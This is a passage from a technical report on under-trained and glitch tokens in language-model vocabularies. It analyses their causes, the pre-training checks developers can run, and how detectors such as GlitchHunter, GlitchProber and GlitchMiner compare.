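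| Pythia | GPT-NeoX | 14 | 993 | 1.4% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 | 17.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 556 | 2,540 | 21.9% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 | 2,966 | 82.6% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 | 5,117 | 61.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 800 | 5,117 | 15.6% |
| Command R | Command R | 306 | 5,012 | 6.1% |
| Command R+ | Command R | 75 | 5,012 | 1.5% |

The tests cover about 2% of each vocabulary, so more tokens are tested in models with larger vocabularies, and percentages are easier to compare than counts. Confirmed under-trained tokens make up about 0.03% of the whole vocabulary in Pythia and 1.6% in Qwen1.5 32B. The true numbers are probably higher in Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2B, because most of the tokens tested in those models were confirmed as under-trained.

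### Same tokenizer, different training text

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 on its own collection of web pages, while GPT-J's developers used the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. GPT-J has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. If the main cause were that models copy text poorly, GPT-J should have had fewer, because it is about four times as large.

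The difference is larger in the second pair. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from the Pile and trained Pythia on the same dataset. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on a different dataset. OLMo has 178 under-trained tokens, compared with 14 in Pythia.

Comparing GPT-J with Pythia, across the two pairs, keeps the training text fixed and changes the tokenizer. Both models were trained on the Pile, are similar in size, and have separate input and output matrices. GPT-J, whose tokenizer was built from other text, has 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, while Pythia has 14. This is the most informative of the three comparisons because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also differ in size and in whether they tie their embeddings.

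None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, because the models' training recipes differ and a recipe can affect which tokens reach the verification stage. For example, Pythia's unseen input rows keep their starting values, so a ranking by norm may miss more under-trained tokens in Pythia than in OLMo. But it would have to miss more than 150 to close the gap. Together, the three comparisons are good evidence that a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model is a major cause of under-trained tokens.

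The mismatch also fits the history of " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Either GPT-2 gave the token a probability of at least 1% after one of the prompts, or the token was not among those tested, so its absence from the GPT-2 list does not mean that GPT-2 handles it well.

### Does a larger model have fewer under-trained tokens?

Gemma 7B has about a quarter as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 2B. Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, has about a quarter as many as Command R, with 35 billion. The models in each pair have the same developer and vocabulary, so a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's does not easily explain the fourfold difference.

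Larger models are probably better at copying, which is what the verification prompts test, and may need less information in a token's row to reproduce the token. Their rows may also be easier to tell apart. *To See the Unseen* found that in Gemma 3, the rows of unused tokens are much less alike in the larger models than in the smallest one. If the first Gemma models follow the same pattern, Gemma 2B receives nearly the same vector for many of its unused tokens, while Gemma 7B receives more distinct ones.

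The amount of training text may also matter. The larger Gemma model trained on more text, so most tokens occurred more often. But doubling a token's count helps only if the token already occurred almost often enough for the model to learn to copy it, and it does nothing for a token that never occurs. The extra text could explain the whole difference only if most of Gemma 2B's 3,161 tokens were close to that threshold.

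Comparing the two lists of tokens would help separate these explanations. If the larger model is only better at copying, nearly all of Gemma 7B's 800 tokens should also be on Gemma 2B's list. Without that comparison, the lower count is weak evidence that the larger model's tokens had more training.

*GlitchPatch* reports counts for models released since 2024, including several that share a vocabulary. These counts are not comparable with those in the 2024 table, because *GlitchPatch* counts a token after a single wrong answer. They can still show how much the result changes between two models with the same vocabulary.

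| First model | Second model | Repetition failures in the second | Failures on any task in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 14% fewer | 28% fewer |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | 7% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | 6% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | 3% fewer | 5% fewer |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has more parameters than Qwen3.6-27B but uses only about three billion of them for each token, so it does less computation per token. In the first three pairs, the model that does more computation per token has fewer failures. Most of the improvement is in spelling and counting. Gemma 4 E4B fails on 12,242 more tokens than Gemma 4 31B, and repetition accounts for only 1,724 of that difference.

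These reductions in repetition failures are far smaller than the fourfold drops of 2024. The tests may explain the difference, because requiring an exact string also flags well-trained tokens that are awkward to copy, such as long runs of punctuation. If models of every size fail on these tokens, the failures hide part of the effect of size on under-trained tokens.

The last pair consists of two releases of the same size. The small change between them suggests that a newer model with an old vocabulary keeps most of its predecessor's problems, although the totals do not show whether the same tokens fail in both.

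### Tokens that come from a single source

Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, an open code model, to single documents in the data used to train its tokenizer. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. A string that appears thousands of times in one file can therefore become a token even if no other file contains it.

Chizhov and colleagues describe an extreme example, token 48263 in StarCoder2. It appears to be a variable or function name, and consists mostly of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor" and its continuation, without spaces. The name misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so the token would be useless even to another project that used the same placeholder. BPE had to build the name from smaller tokens, many of which are also under-trained. Joining *n* pieces into one string can take up to *n* − 1 merges, each of which adds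 a token, so one long repeated name can add dozens of tokens to a vocabulary.

Chizhov and colleagues found the same problem in an ordinary BPE tokenizer they built from 36,052 code files. Its first 5,000 merges produced "FHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants" from one PHP project and "chordie" from a repository called guitartools. They then tried different rules for choosing the next merge and trained a small model with each resulting tokenizer. In the table, *F* is the number of times a pair occurs, and *R* and *L* are the numbers of repositories and programming languages it occurs in.

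| Rule for choosing the next merge | Confirmed, of 646 tested |
|---|---|
| Highest *F* (ordinary BPE) | 640 |
| Highest *F* × log(*R* + 1) | 202 |
| Highest *F* × *L* | 151 |
| Highest *F* × log *R* | 72 |
| Highest *F*, skipping pairs found in fewer than four languages | 52 |
| Highest *F* × log *R* × *L* | 44 |

The second and fourth rules have nearly the same formula but treat pairs from a single repository very differently. Suppose one pair occurs 20,000 times in one repository and another occurs 1,500 times across 1,000 repositories. With natural logarithms, log(*R* + 1) gives them scores of about 13,860 and 10,360, so BPE still merges the first pair before the second. With log *R*, the first pair scores zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so BPE merges the second pair first. Replacing log(*R* + 1) with log *R* cut the number of confirmed tokens from 202 to 72.

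The models had the same design and were trained on the same code, so the results are strong evidence that source-specific text caused most of the confirmed tokens under ordinary BPE. The changes did not make the tokenizers less efficient, and compression improved slightly, from 3.623 bytes per token with ordinary BPE to 3.642 with the last rule. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and differences as small as 52 versus 44 may be due to chance.

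The tokens that remain near the unused ones under the last rule are mostly leftover pieces of longer words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". A rule that favors widely used strings does not remove them, because the longer words are common. Removing them requires a rule that deletes leftovers, like the one in *BPE Gets Picky*.

### Vocabularies borrowed from other developers

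Llama 3 and Qwen both extend the vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-4. Land and Bartolo found under-trained code tokens in both families that came from this shared part. A company that adopts another's vocabulary also inherits the tokens that exist only because of the other company's data. Consistent with this, the audit by Liu and colleagues lists Llama 3.1 8B, a later model with Llama 3's vocabulary, among the models with reachable near-zero rows in their weights.

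Which borrowed tokens go unused depends on the new model's training data. Chizhov and colleagues sorted the lowest-scoring 2% of tokens in three code models by type. They did not verify these tokens with prompts, so the tokens in the table are only suspected of being under-trained.

| Type of token | StarCoder2 3B | CodeGemma 7B | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 2.6% | 60.9% | 92.9% |
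| Variable and function names | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Other Latin words | 33.3% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Punctuation | 12.2% | 10.2% | 4.1% |

StarCoder2 has a small vocabulary made for code, and its suspect tokens are mostly names from particular projects. The other two models use large vocabularies made for general text, and most of their suspect tokens are not in the Latin alphabet. Only four of the roughly 3,000 suspect tokens in Qwen2.5 Coder are variable or function names. A plausible reason is that the inherited code tokens appeared often enough in the large amounts of code used for training, while words in less common languages remained rare.

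Names from software still cause errors in recent models. *GlitchPatch* gives the example of "fortawesome", a single token that a model described as a game about building forts. When the name had a space in it, "fort awesome", the model correctly described it as a library of icons.

### Line endings, emojis and added tokens

Other under-trained tokens come from differences between how developers prepare text for the tokenizer and for the model. Land and Bartolo found sequences containing carriage returns among Mistral's under-trained tokens. A carriage return is a character that Windows puts before the line feed at the end of each line, while most other systems use the line feed alone. If the tokenizer's training text contains carriage returns but a later cleaning step removes them from the model's, tokens that include one never appear in the model's training data. This probably explains such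 tokens in general, but confirming it for a particular model requires access to the developer's data.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for comparing tokenizers, reports that some of its models for mathematics and code had a token for the carriage return, although their training data never contained the character. The tests scored these models on text that contained it.

Tokens that developers add by hand can also fail because the tokenizer's rules never produce them. The unreachable emojis that Cohere added to Command R are an example.

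The toy tokenizer from the start of the report shows how this can happen. It merges "a" and "r" first, then "ar" and "p". Suppose a developer copies the token "karp" from a second tokenizer, which builds it from "ka" and "rp", and adds those merges to the end of the toy tokenizer's merge list. When the extended tokenizer reads "karp", the old merges run first and produce "k" and "arp". The pieces "ka" and "rp" never form, so the tokenizer never produces the new token.

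Continued tokenizer training avoids this problem by choosing new merges from text that the old tokenizer has already split. In the example, it would find "k" next to "arp" and merge those two. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compared this method with copying tokens from an independent tokenizer. For the largest extension tested, the method reduced the number of unreachable tokens by the following amounts:

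| Language | Llama 3 vocabulary | Qwen2.5 vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbek | 6,400 | 6,834 |
| Vietnamese | 851 | 991 |
| Urdu | 1,392 | 37 |

In the Urdu row, the same kind of extension did far more damage in one vocabulary than in the other. The damage therefore depends on the existing merges as well as the language, so a developer has to test each combination separately.

### Chinese spam phrases in the GPT-4o vocabulary

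Land and Bartolo also discussed Chinese advertising phrases in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and later used for GPT-5 and gpt-oss. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled the vocabulary's roughly 1,660 tokens with more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773 (46.6%) as "polluted", meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless phrases. Of these, 459 refer to online gambling and 219 to adult content.

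The researchers trained a language model to use search results to apply the same labels to other developers' vocabularies. It labeled 48 tokens as polluted in the vocabulary of Qwen2 to Qwen3 (1% of its long Chinese tokens) and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's (0.17%).

The experts also labelled the older GPT-4 vocabulary and found no polluted tokens in it, perhaps because it has few long Chinese tokens that could be spam phrases. Llama 3's vocabulary, which extends GPT-4's, has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, calculated from the percentages in the study, and GPT-4's can hardly have more. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest, which is that GPT-4's training text may have been cleaner.

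The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to repeat and explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Normal, repeated | Polluted, repeated | Normal, explained | Polluted, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
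| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |
| o3-mini | 89.6 | 33.1 | 89.0 | 30.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary and splits these phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them, so the phrases are not inherently hard to copy. Its score for explaining phrases fell by 13.9 points on the polluted ones, which suggests that some are simply obscure. GPT-4o's score fell by 44.3 points. Roughly 30 points of that drop may therefore be due to the tokens, although the two models also differ in other ways.

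These failures could occur even if the phrases were common in GPT-4o's training text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose that the phrases appeared often in its initial training but not in the later stages that train it to answer questions. They found one gambling phrase 67 times on a Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of web text. The spam came before and after the ordinary news. A model trained on such pages would learn which spam phrases occur together but not what they mean.

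When given a polluted token, the models tend to produce other polluted tokens. This fits the account above, because tokens that had never occurred in training should hardly ever appear in an answer. The high input norms that Finke found for some of the same kinds of phrases in gpt-oss are also evidence of substantial exposure during training. At least some of these tokens are probably glitch tokens that appeared often in training, but in text from which the model could learn little about them.

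Spam in a vocabulary is therefore a separate problem from under-training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* draws the same distinction for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It found groups of objectionable words along the strongest directions of the model's output matrix and takes this as a sign that the words were overrepresented in training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common the spam was. They trained tokenizers on public text and fitted the relationship between a token's ID and its frequency. From the ID of one token, the name of an adult-film actress, they inferred that related pages may make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. But a token's ID reflects only the text used to train the tokenizer, so the estimate applies to the model's training data only if the two datasets had a similar mix of content.

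### What developers can check before a full training run

Many of these problems take little work to find before the main training run, when developers can still change the vocabulary without retraining a large model. Land and Bartolo recommend several checks, and later work adds others.

1. Count every token in the model's own training text. Developers often tokenize this text in advance, so the count costs little. Tokens that are absent or very rare are candidates for removal.
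2. Count the sources of each token as well as its occurrences. A high count from a single repository or website is a warning sign, even if the token appears often enough for the model to learn it.
3. Prepare text in the same way for the tokenizer, the model and the finished product. Carriage returns, tabs and control symbols that appear as ordinary text need particular care.
4. Check that the vocabulary covers every byte that can occur in valid text.
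5. Run the reachability test on every token, and repeat it after adding tokens by hand or changing the tokenizer software.
6. Train a small model with a few reserved tokens, then run the indicators and verification prompts on it.

The fourth check guards against text that the tokenizer cannot represent at all, which is the opposite problem from an under-trained token. Of the 44 tokenizers trained for *TokEval*, three had only 224 of the 256 possible bytes and no token containing an opening curly bracket. The training software had included only the bytes that occurred in its English sample. A model using one of these tokenizers could not read most program code correctly.

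Including all 256 bytes prevents this but adds untrained tokens for the thirteen bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, which developers can safely leave out.

The small model in the last check can be trained with little compute. Chizhov and colleagues trained theirs on 15.7 billion tokens, using two graphics processors per model. *MUTANT* used dummy tokens in a larger model to compare two vocabularies. If the small model has separate input and output matrices, distances in the output matrix are a better guide than input norms, which may change little in a short training run.

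A small model is also likely to fail to repeat more tokens than the full-sized one, as the Gemma and Command R pairs suggest. Its count of these tokens is useful for choosing between tokenizers tested at the same model size, but it does not predict the final model's count.

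## How do other detectors compare with these weight-based scores?

Land and Bartolo rank tokens by their weights and use prompts only to check the lowest-scoring 2%. Other detectors use more information, such as the values a model computes while it reads a token. Most look for glitch tokens, which cause abnormal output, rather than under-trained tokens, which were rare in training. A detector that finds more tokens is therefore not necessarily better at finding under-trained ones.

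### Searching among neighbouring tokens

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* introduced a detector called GlitchHunter in April 2024. It relies on the observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding matrix, and it narrows the vocabulary in rounds:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links to the closer ones.
2. Split this network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.
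3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster with prompts.
4. Drop every cluster in which no tested token failed.
5. Repeat with the remaining tokens until a round drops nothing, and report whatever is left.

If token $j$ is a neighbour of token $i$ at distance $d_{ij}$, the strength of their link is:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, whose link always has strength 1. The software sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each token so that the token's 50 links add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. A token in a sparse region therefore has links as strong in total as those of a token in a crowded one.

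The stopping rule favours precision over recall. Suppose 100 clusters remain and each supplies one token for testing. If 5% of the remaining tokens are normal, the chance that all 100 tested tokens fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the search almost certainly continues. If only 0.5% are normal, the chance is 61%. The final list should therefore contain few normal tokens. But the search loses all the glitch tokens in any cluster whose sample happens to contain only normal tokens.

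The results on eight open models fit this pattern. On average, 99.4% of the reported tokens were glitch tokens (the precision), but the lists contained only 63.2% of all glitch tokens (the recall). The search took an average of 83 minutes per model, calculated from the published times, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token. Someone who needs to test a model only once would do better to test every token, because the search saves less than five hours and misses more than a third of the glitch tokens.

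Two oddities make these figures less reliable. As a baseline, the researchers averaged 100 random draws of half the vocabulary. Each draw should contain about 50% of the glitch tokens on average, but the published figure is 39%. The results also imply exactly 349 glitch tokens in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, which is less than 1% of the vocabulary. Under the paper's three-task definition, GPT-2 small should have far more than 349 from failures on the length task alone, so the researchers may have used a narrower test or a shared list for these two models.

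### Classifying tokens by the model's activations

Embeddings show what goes into a model, but not what happens to it afterwards. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, looked at activations, the values that a model computes while processing a prompt. They recorded the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, and two sets of values from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. In Llama 2 7B, glitch tokens and normal tokens differed most in layers 19 to 31 of 32. The detector uses layers 19 to 28 and works as follows:

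1. Take a random 10% of the vocabulary and ask the model to repeat each token.
2. Record the activations for these tokens and label each token as normal or a glitch.
3. Reduce the activations to 75 values per token with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
4. Train a support vector machine on the labelled tokens. This classifier looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups.
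5. Run the model once on each remaining token and classify its activations.
6. Ask the model to repeat each token that the classifier flagged, and discard those it repeats correctly.

The last step guarantees a precision of 100%, because a glitch token is defined as one that fails this repetition prompt. With the classifier alone, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for Llama 2 fell from 0.85 to 0.61. This implies that only about half of the flagged tokens were glitch tokens.

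Across five open models, GlitchProber found 64.5% of the glitch tokens in an average of 87 minutes. GlitchHunter found 26.5% in 473 minutes, and testing every token took almost 27 hours. The comparison with testing every token overstates how much time GlitchProber saves, because the full search also included spelling and length tasks, while GlitchProber used only repetition.

Increasing the sample from 10% to 70% of the vocabulary raised recall for Llama 2 only from 69% to 78%. A 70% sample should already contain about 70% of the glitch tokens, so these figures probably cover only the tokens outside the sample.

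GlitchHunter's drop in recall comes mostly from the changed definition. In Llama 2 7B, it found about 1,494 glitch tokens in its original evaluation and 1,955 in this one. But the total number of glitch tokens rose from about 2,300 to 6,425, so its recall fell from 65% to 30%.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues found the larger total with what looks like a narrower test, which required only repetition. The difference is probably due to the wording of the prompts. The earlier prompts included worked examples and began the answer for the model, while the new one only asked it to repeat the token. A single request like this can fail for reasons unrelated to the token. Their results imply about 28,000 glitch tokens in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B, though they tested only 5,117.

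### Searching for uncertainty

The search in *GlitchMiner*, first posted in October 2024 and published in its latest form in March 2026, looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token $t$, begins the answer, and calculates the entropy of the model's next prediction:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

$p_v$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. If the model gives one token 98% and two others 1% each, the entropy is 0.11. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39.

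Calculating the entropy for a whole vocabulary would require a prompt for every token, so the method estimates it from a gradient. It starts from one token, $c$, and estimates the entropy of a nearby token as:

$$\hat{H}(t) = H(c) + \nabla_e H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$$

The gradient $\nabla_e H(c)$ gives the rate at which entropy changes as the input row changes. If $c$ has an entropy of 2.0 and a gradient of (0.5, −1), and a neighbour's row differs from $c$'s by (0.2, −0.3), the neighbour's estimated entropy is 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. This estimate is reliable only over short distances, so at each step the software considers only the 32 nearest untested neighbours. It tests the eight with the highest estimates using repetition prompts, then continues from the one with the highest actual entropy.

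The search gave similar results whether it started from random tokens or from the usual choice, the token with the smallest norm. Larger neighbourhoods generally made the search worse, as expected if the estimates lose accuracy with distance.

*GlitchMiner* reports that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in all ten models tested. However, a search for high entropy could miss a token that a model gets wrong confidently, because confident predictions have low entropy. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT very reliably replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute".

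### A direct comparison with the indicators

*GlitchMiner* also compares its search with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's method. The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found among its first 2,000 candidates, for five of the ten models.

| Model | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner | GlitchHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 186 | 532 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 1,164 | 56 |
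| Mistral 7B | 130 | 302 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 983 | 1,089 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,893 | 1,839 | 180 |
| Average of all ten | 886 | 980 | 83 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over the indicators was 10.7%, and about four-fifths of it came from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The indicators were slightly ahead for Qwen2.5, where both methods were close to the maximum. They also found more glitch tokens in the first 1,000 candidates for Llama 3.1, 664 against 568.

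The comparison appears to apply GlitchMiner's three-prompt repetition test to all three methods, which makes it fairer than comparing published totals. But that test is broader than Land and Bartolo's 1% rule. It also suits GlitchMiner, because GlitchMiner's search uses one of the three prompts to measure entropy.

The choice of indicator may also have affected the results. *GlitchMiner* describes Land and Bartolo's method as a search for small norms, but Land and Bartolo recommend distances from reference tokens for models with tied embeddings, which include the Gemma 2 family. If the comparison used norms for those models, it did not test their recommended method.

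GlitchHunter's hit rate of about 4% seems incompatible with its original precision of 99%. This may be because the limit of 2,000 candidates stopped it too early. Its first round tests a random 5% of the vocabulary, which is 1,600 tokens for Llama 2 and about 7,600 for Qwen2.5. A limit of 2,000 would leave few or no candidates for the later rounds that narrow the search.

GlitchMiner probably adds only a modest amount of computation. Testing 2,000 candidates with three prompts each takes 6,000 prompts, whichever method selected them. With eight candidates per step, GlitchMiner adds 250 gradient calculations. These need more memory than reading norms, and GlitchMiner has to run the model to choose its candidates.

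The results favour GlitchMiner for finding glitch tokens under this definition, especially in models where a small norm is a poor indicator of glitch tokens, but they do not show that it finds more under-trained tokens. The 346 extra tokens in Llama 2 could be rare ones that the norm-based score missed, or common ones that this chat model copies badly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require token counts from the training text.

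### Reading the singular vectors of the output matrix

A method published in May 2026 goes back to using only weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applies singular value decomposition to the output matrix:

$$E_{\text{out}} = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, ordered by importance. The singular value $S_k$ measures how strongly the vocabulary's rows extend along direction $k$, and the entry $U_{vk}$ gives token $v$'s share of that extent. For each of the first 30 directions, the method lists the 20 tokens with the highest entries in $U$. In Gemma 2 2B, the most coherent list consists of English words spelled with the long "s" of old printed books.

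To find glitch tokens, the paper proposes a score for each token:

$$\text{WPS}(v) = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{vk}|$$

A low score marks a token as suspicious. Since $S_k U_{vk}$ is the row's coordinate along direction $k$, the score is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, while the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A row with coordinates (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and a score of 7, while for (5, 0) both are 5. The score is therefore closely related to the norm of the output row and, in an untied model, also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin.

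The method flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the mean. It flagged 4.9% of the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.2% in Gemma 2 2B. These percentages are not estimates of how many tokens are faulty, because the cutoff would flag about 2.3% of any normally distributed set of scores.

The paper leaves measurements of accuracy and comparisons with other detectors to future work. In gpt-oss-120b, reserved tokens have the lowest scores, which is a good sign. Chinese phrases from lottery and gambling spam score just above them, as does a token already known to cause glitches. Finding one known token is weak evidence, since a random 4.9% of the vocabulary would include it about one time in 20. In Gemma 2 2B, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control characters, which the paper does not consider typical glitch tokens.

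The evidence on the Chinese phrases may also conflict with Finke's finding that some gambling phrases in gpt-oss have unusually high input norms. If the same phrases are on both lists, their input rows suggest heavy exposure in training, while their output rows suggest very little. Comparing the lists token by token would show whether the two matrices give conflicting evidence about the same tokens.

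### Can odd vocabulary come from too much training text?

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* attributes the objectionable words along strong directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B to over-representation in training rather than rarity. These words appear in both the base and instruction-tuned models, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from the original training.

The evidence for over-representation is weaker, because it comes from singular values and not from counts in the training text. A singular value combines the coordinates of the whole vocabulary:

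$$S_k^2 = \sum_v (S_k U_{vk})^2$$

Many small coordinates along one direction can add up to a large singular value. If 6,000 unused tokens each had a coordinate of 0.2 along the same direction, they would give it a singular value of at least √(6,000 × 0.04), or about 15.5. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the second to twentieth singular values lie between 14.3 and 22.9. Training can push unused tokens in a shared direction, so under-trained tokens could in principle produce a large singular value too.

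The lists also show only one end of each direction. Reversing the signs of a column of $U$ and the matching column of $V$ leaves the matrix unchanged, but replaces the 20 highest tokens with the 20 lowest. It is still plausible that spam and adult content are over-represented, since both can be common on the web, but confirming this would require token counts.

### Why the methods produce different lists

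The table compares what each method needs and what it counts as a hit.

| Method | What it needs | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's indicators | Weights, then prompts for the lowest 2% | Probability below 1% after all three prompts |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings and prompts for samples from each cluster | Failure to repeat, spell or give the length |
| GlitchProber | Activations for every token, and prompts for a sample and the suspects | Failure on one repetition prompt |
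| GlitchMiner | Embeddings, gradients and prompts | Never the top choice after three repetition prompts |
| Singular-vector score | Output matrix | A low score, with no test of behaviour |

A rare token can pass every repetition test. The model only has to recognize the token's input row and give its output row a high enough score, and it may learn to do both from a few occurrences in training. Most of the lowest-scoring tokens in OLMo v1.7 passed Land and Bartolo's prompts.

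A common token can fail a spelling test because the model receives a number instead of letters. It has to learn the spelling indirectly, for example from texts that break the word into smaller tokens. According to *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 Turbo spelled the common English word "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". Llama 2 13B spelled "marzo", Italian for March, as "m-a-r-c-h-o", apparently mixing the two languages. Both tokens count as glitch tokens under the three-task definition, but neither error suggests that the token was rare.

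The same problem affects claims about newer detectors. Tang and colleagues reported in August 2026 that GlitchQuiz surpasses existing methods, but a higher count is informative only if all the methods are evaluated with the same test.

### Sticky tokens in text-embedding models

Text-embedding models need a different definition of abnormal behaviour because they do not generate text. They turn a whole passage into one vector, and search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies tokens that distort these comparisons.

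In the base version of Sentence-T5, adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" several times to one of two sentences pulls their similarity toward about 0.8, whatever the sentences mean. Adding "and" has much less effect. The value 0.8 is close to the mean similarity between the model's own token embeddings. Chen and colleagues call a token sticky if, for any two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$|\text{Sim}(s_1, I(s_2, t, n)) - u| \le \epsilon$$

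Here $I(s_2, t, n)$ is the second sentence with $n$ copies of token $t$ inserted, $u$ is the mean similarity between token embeddings, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. The condition must hold whether the copies are inserted at the beginning, at the end or in random places.

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so the detector keeps only pairs whose similarity starts below the mean and removes tokens that it cannot decode or reach from ordinary text. It measures how much each remaining token raises similarity in a sample of pairs, then checks the top 2% of tokens on all the pairs it kept. This procedure doesn't test whether a token also lowers high similarities.

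Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models. Many are special tokens, unused entries or word fragments, which are also common among under-trained tokens. But the list also includes "hello" in one model and "human" and "carpet" in another, and these ordinary words are unlikely to have been rare in training. In some models, inserting sticky tokens reduced retrieval accuracy on NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark, by more than half.
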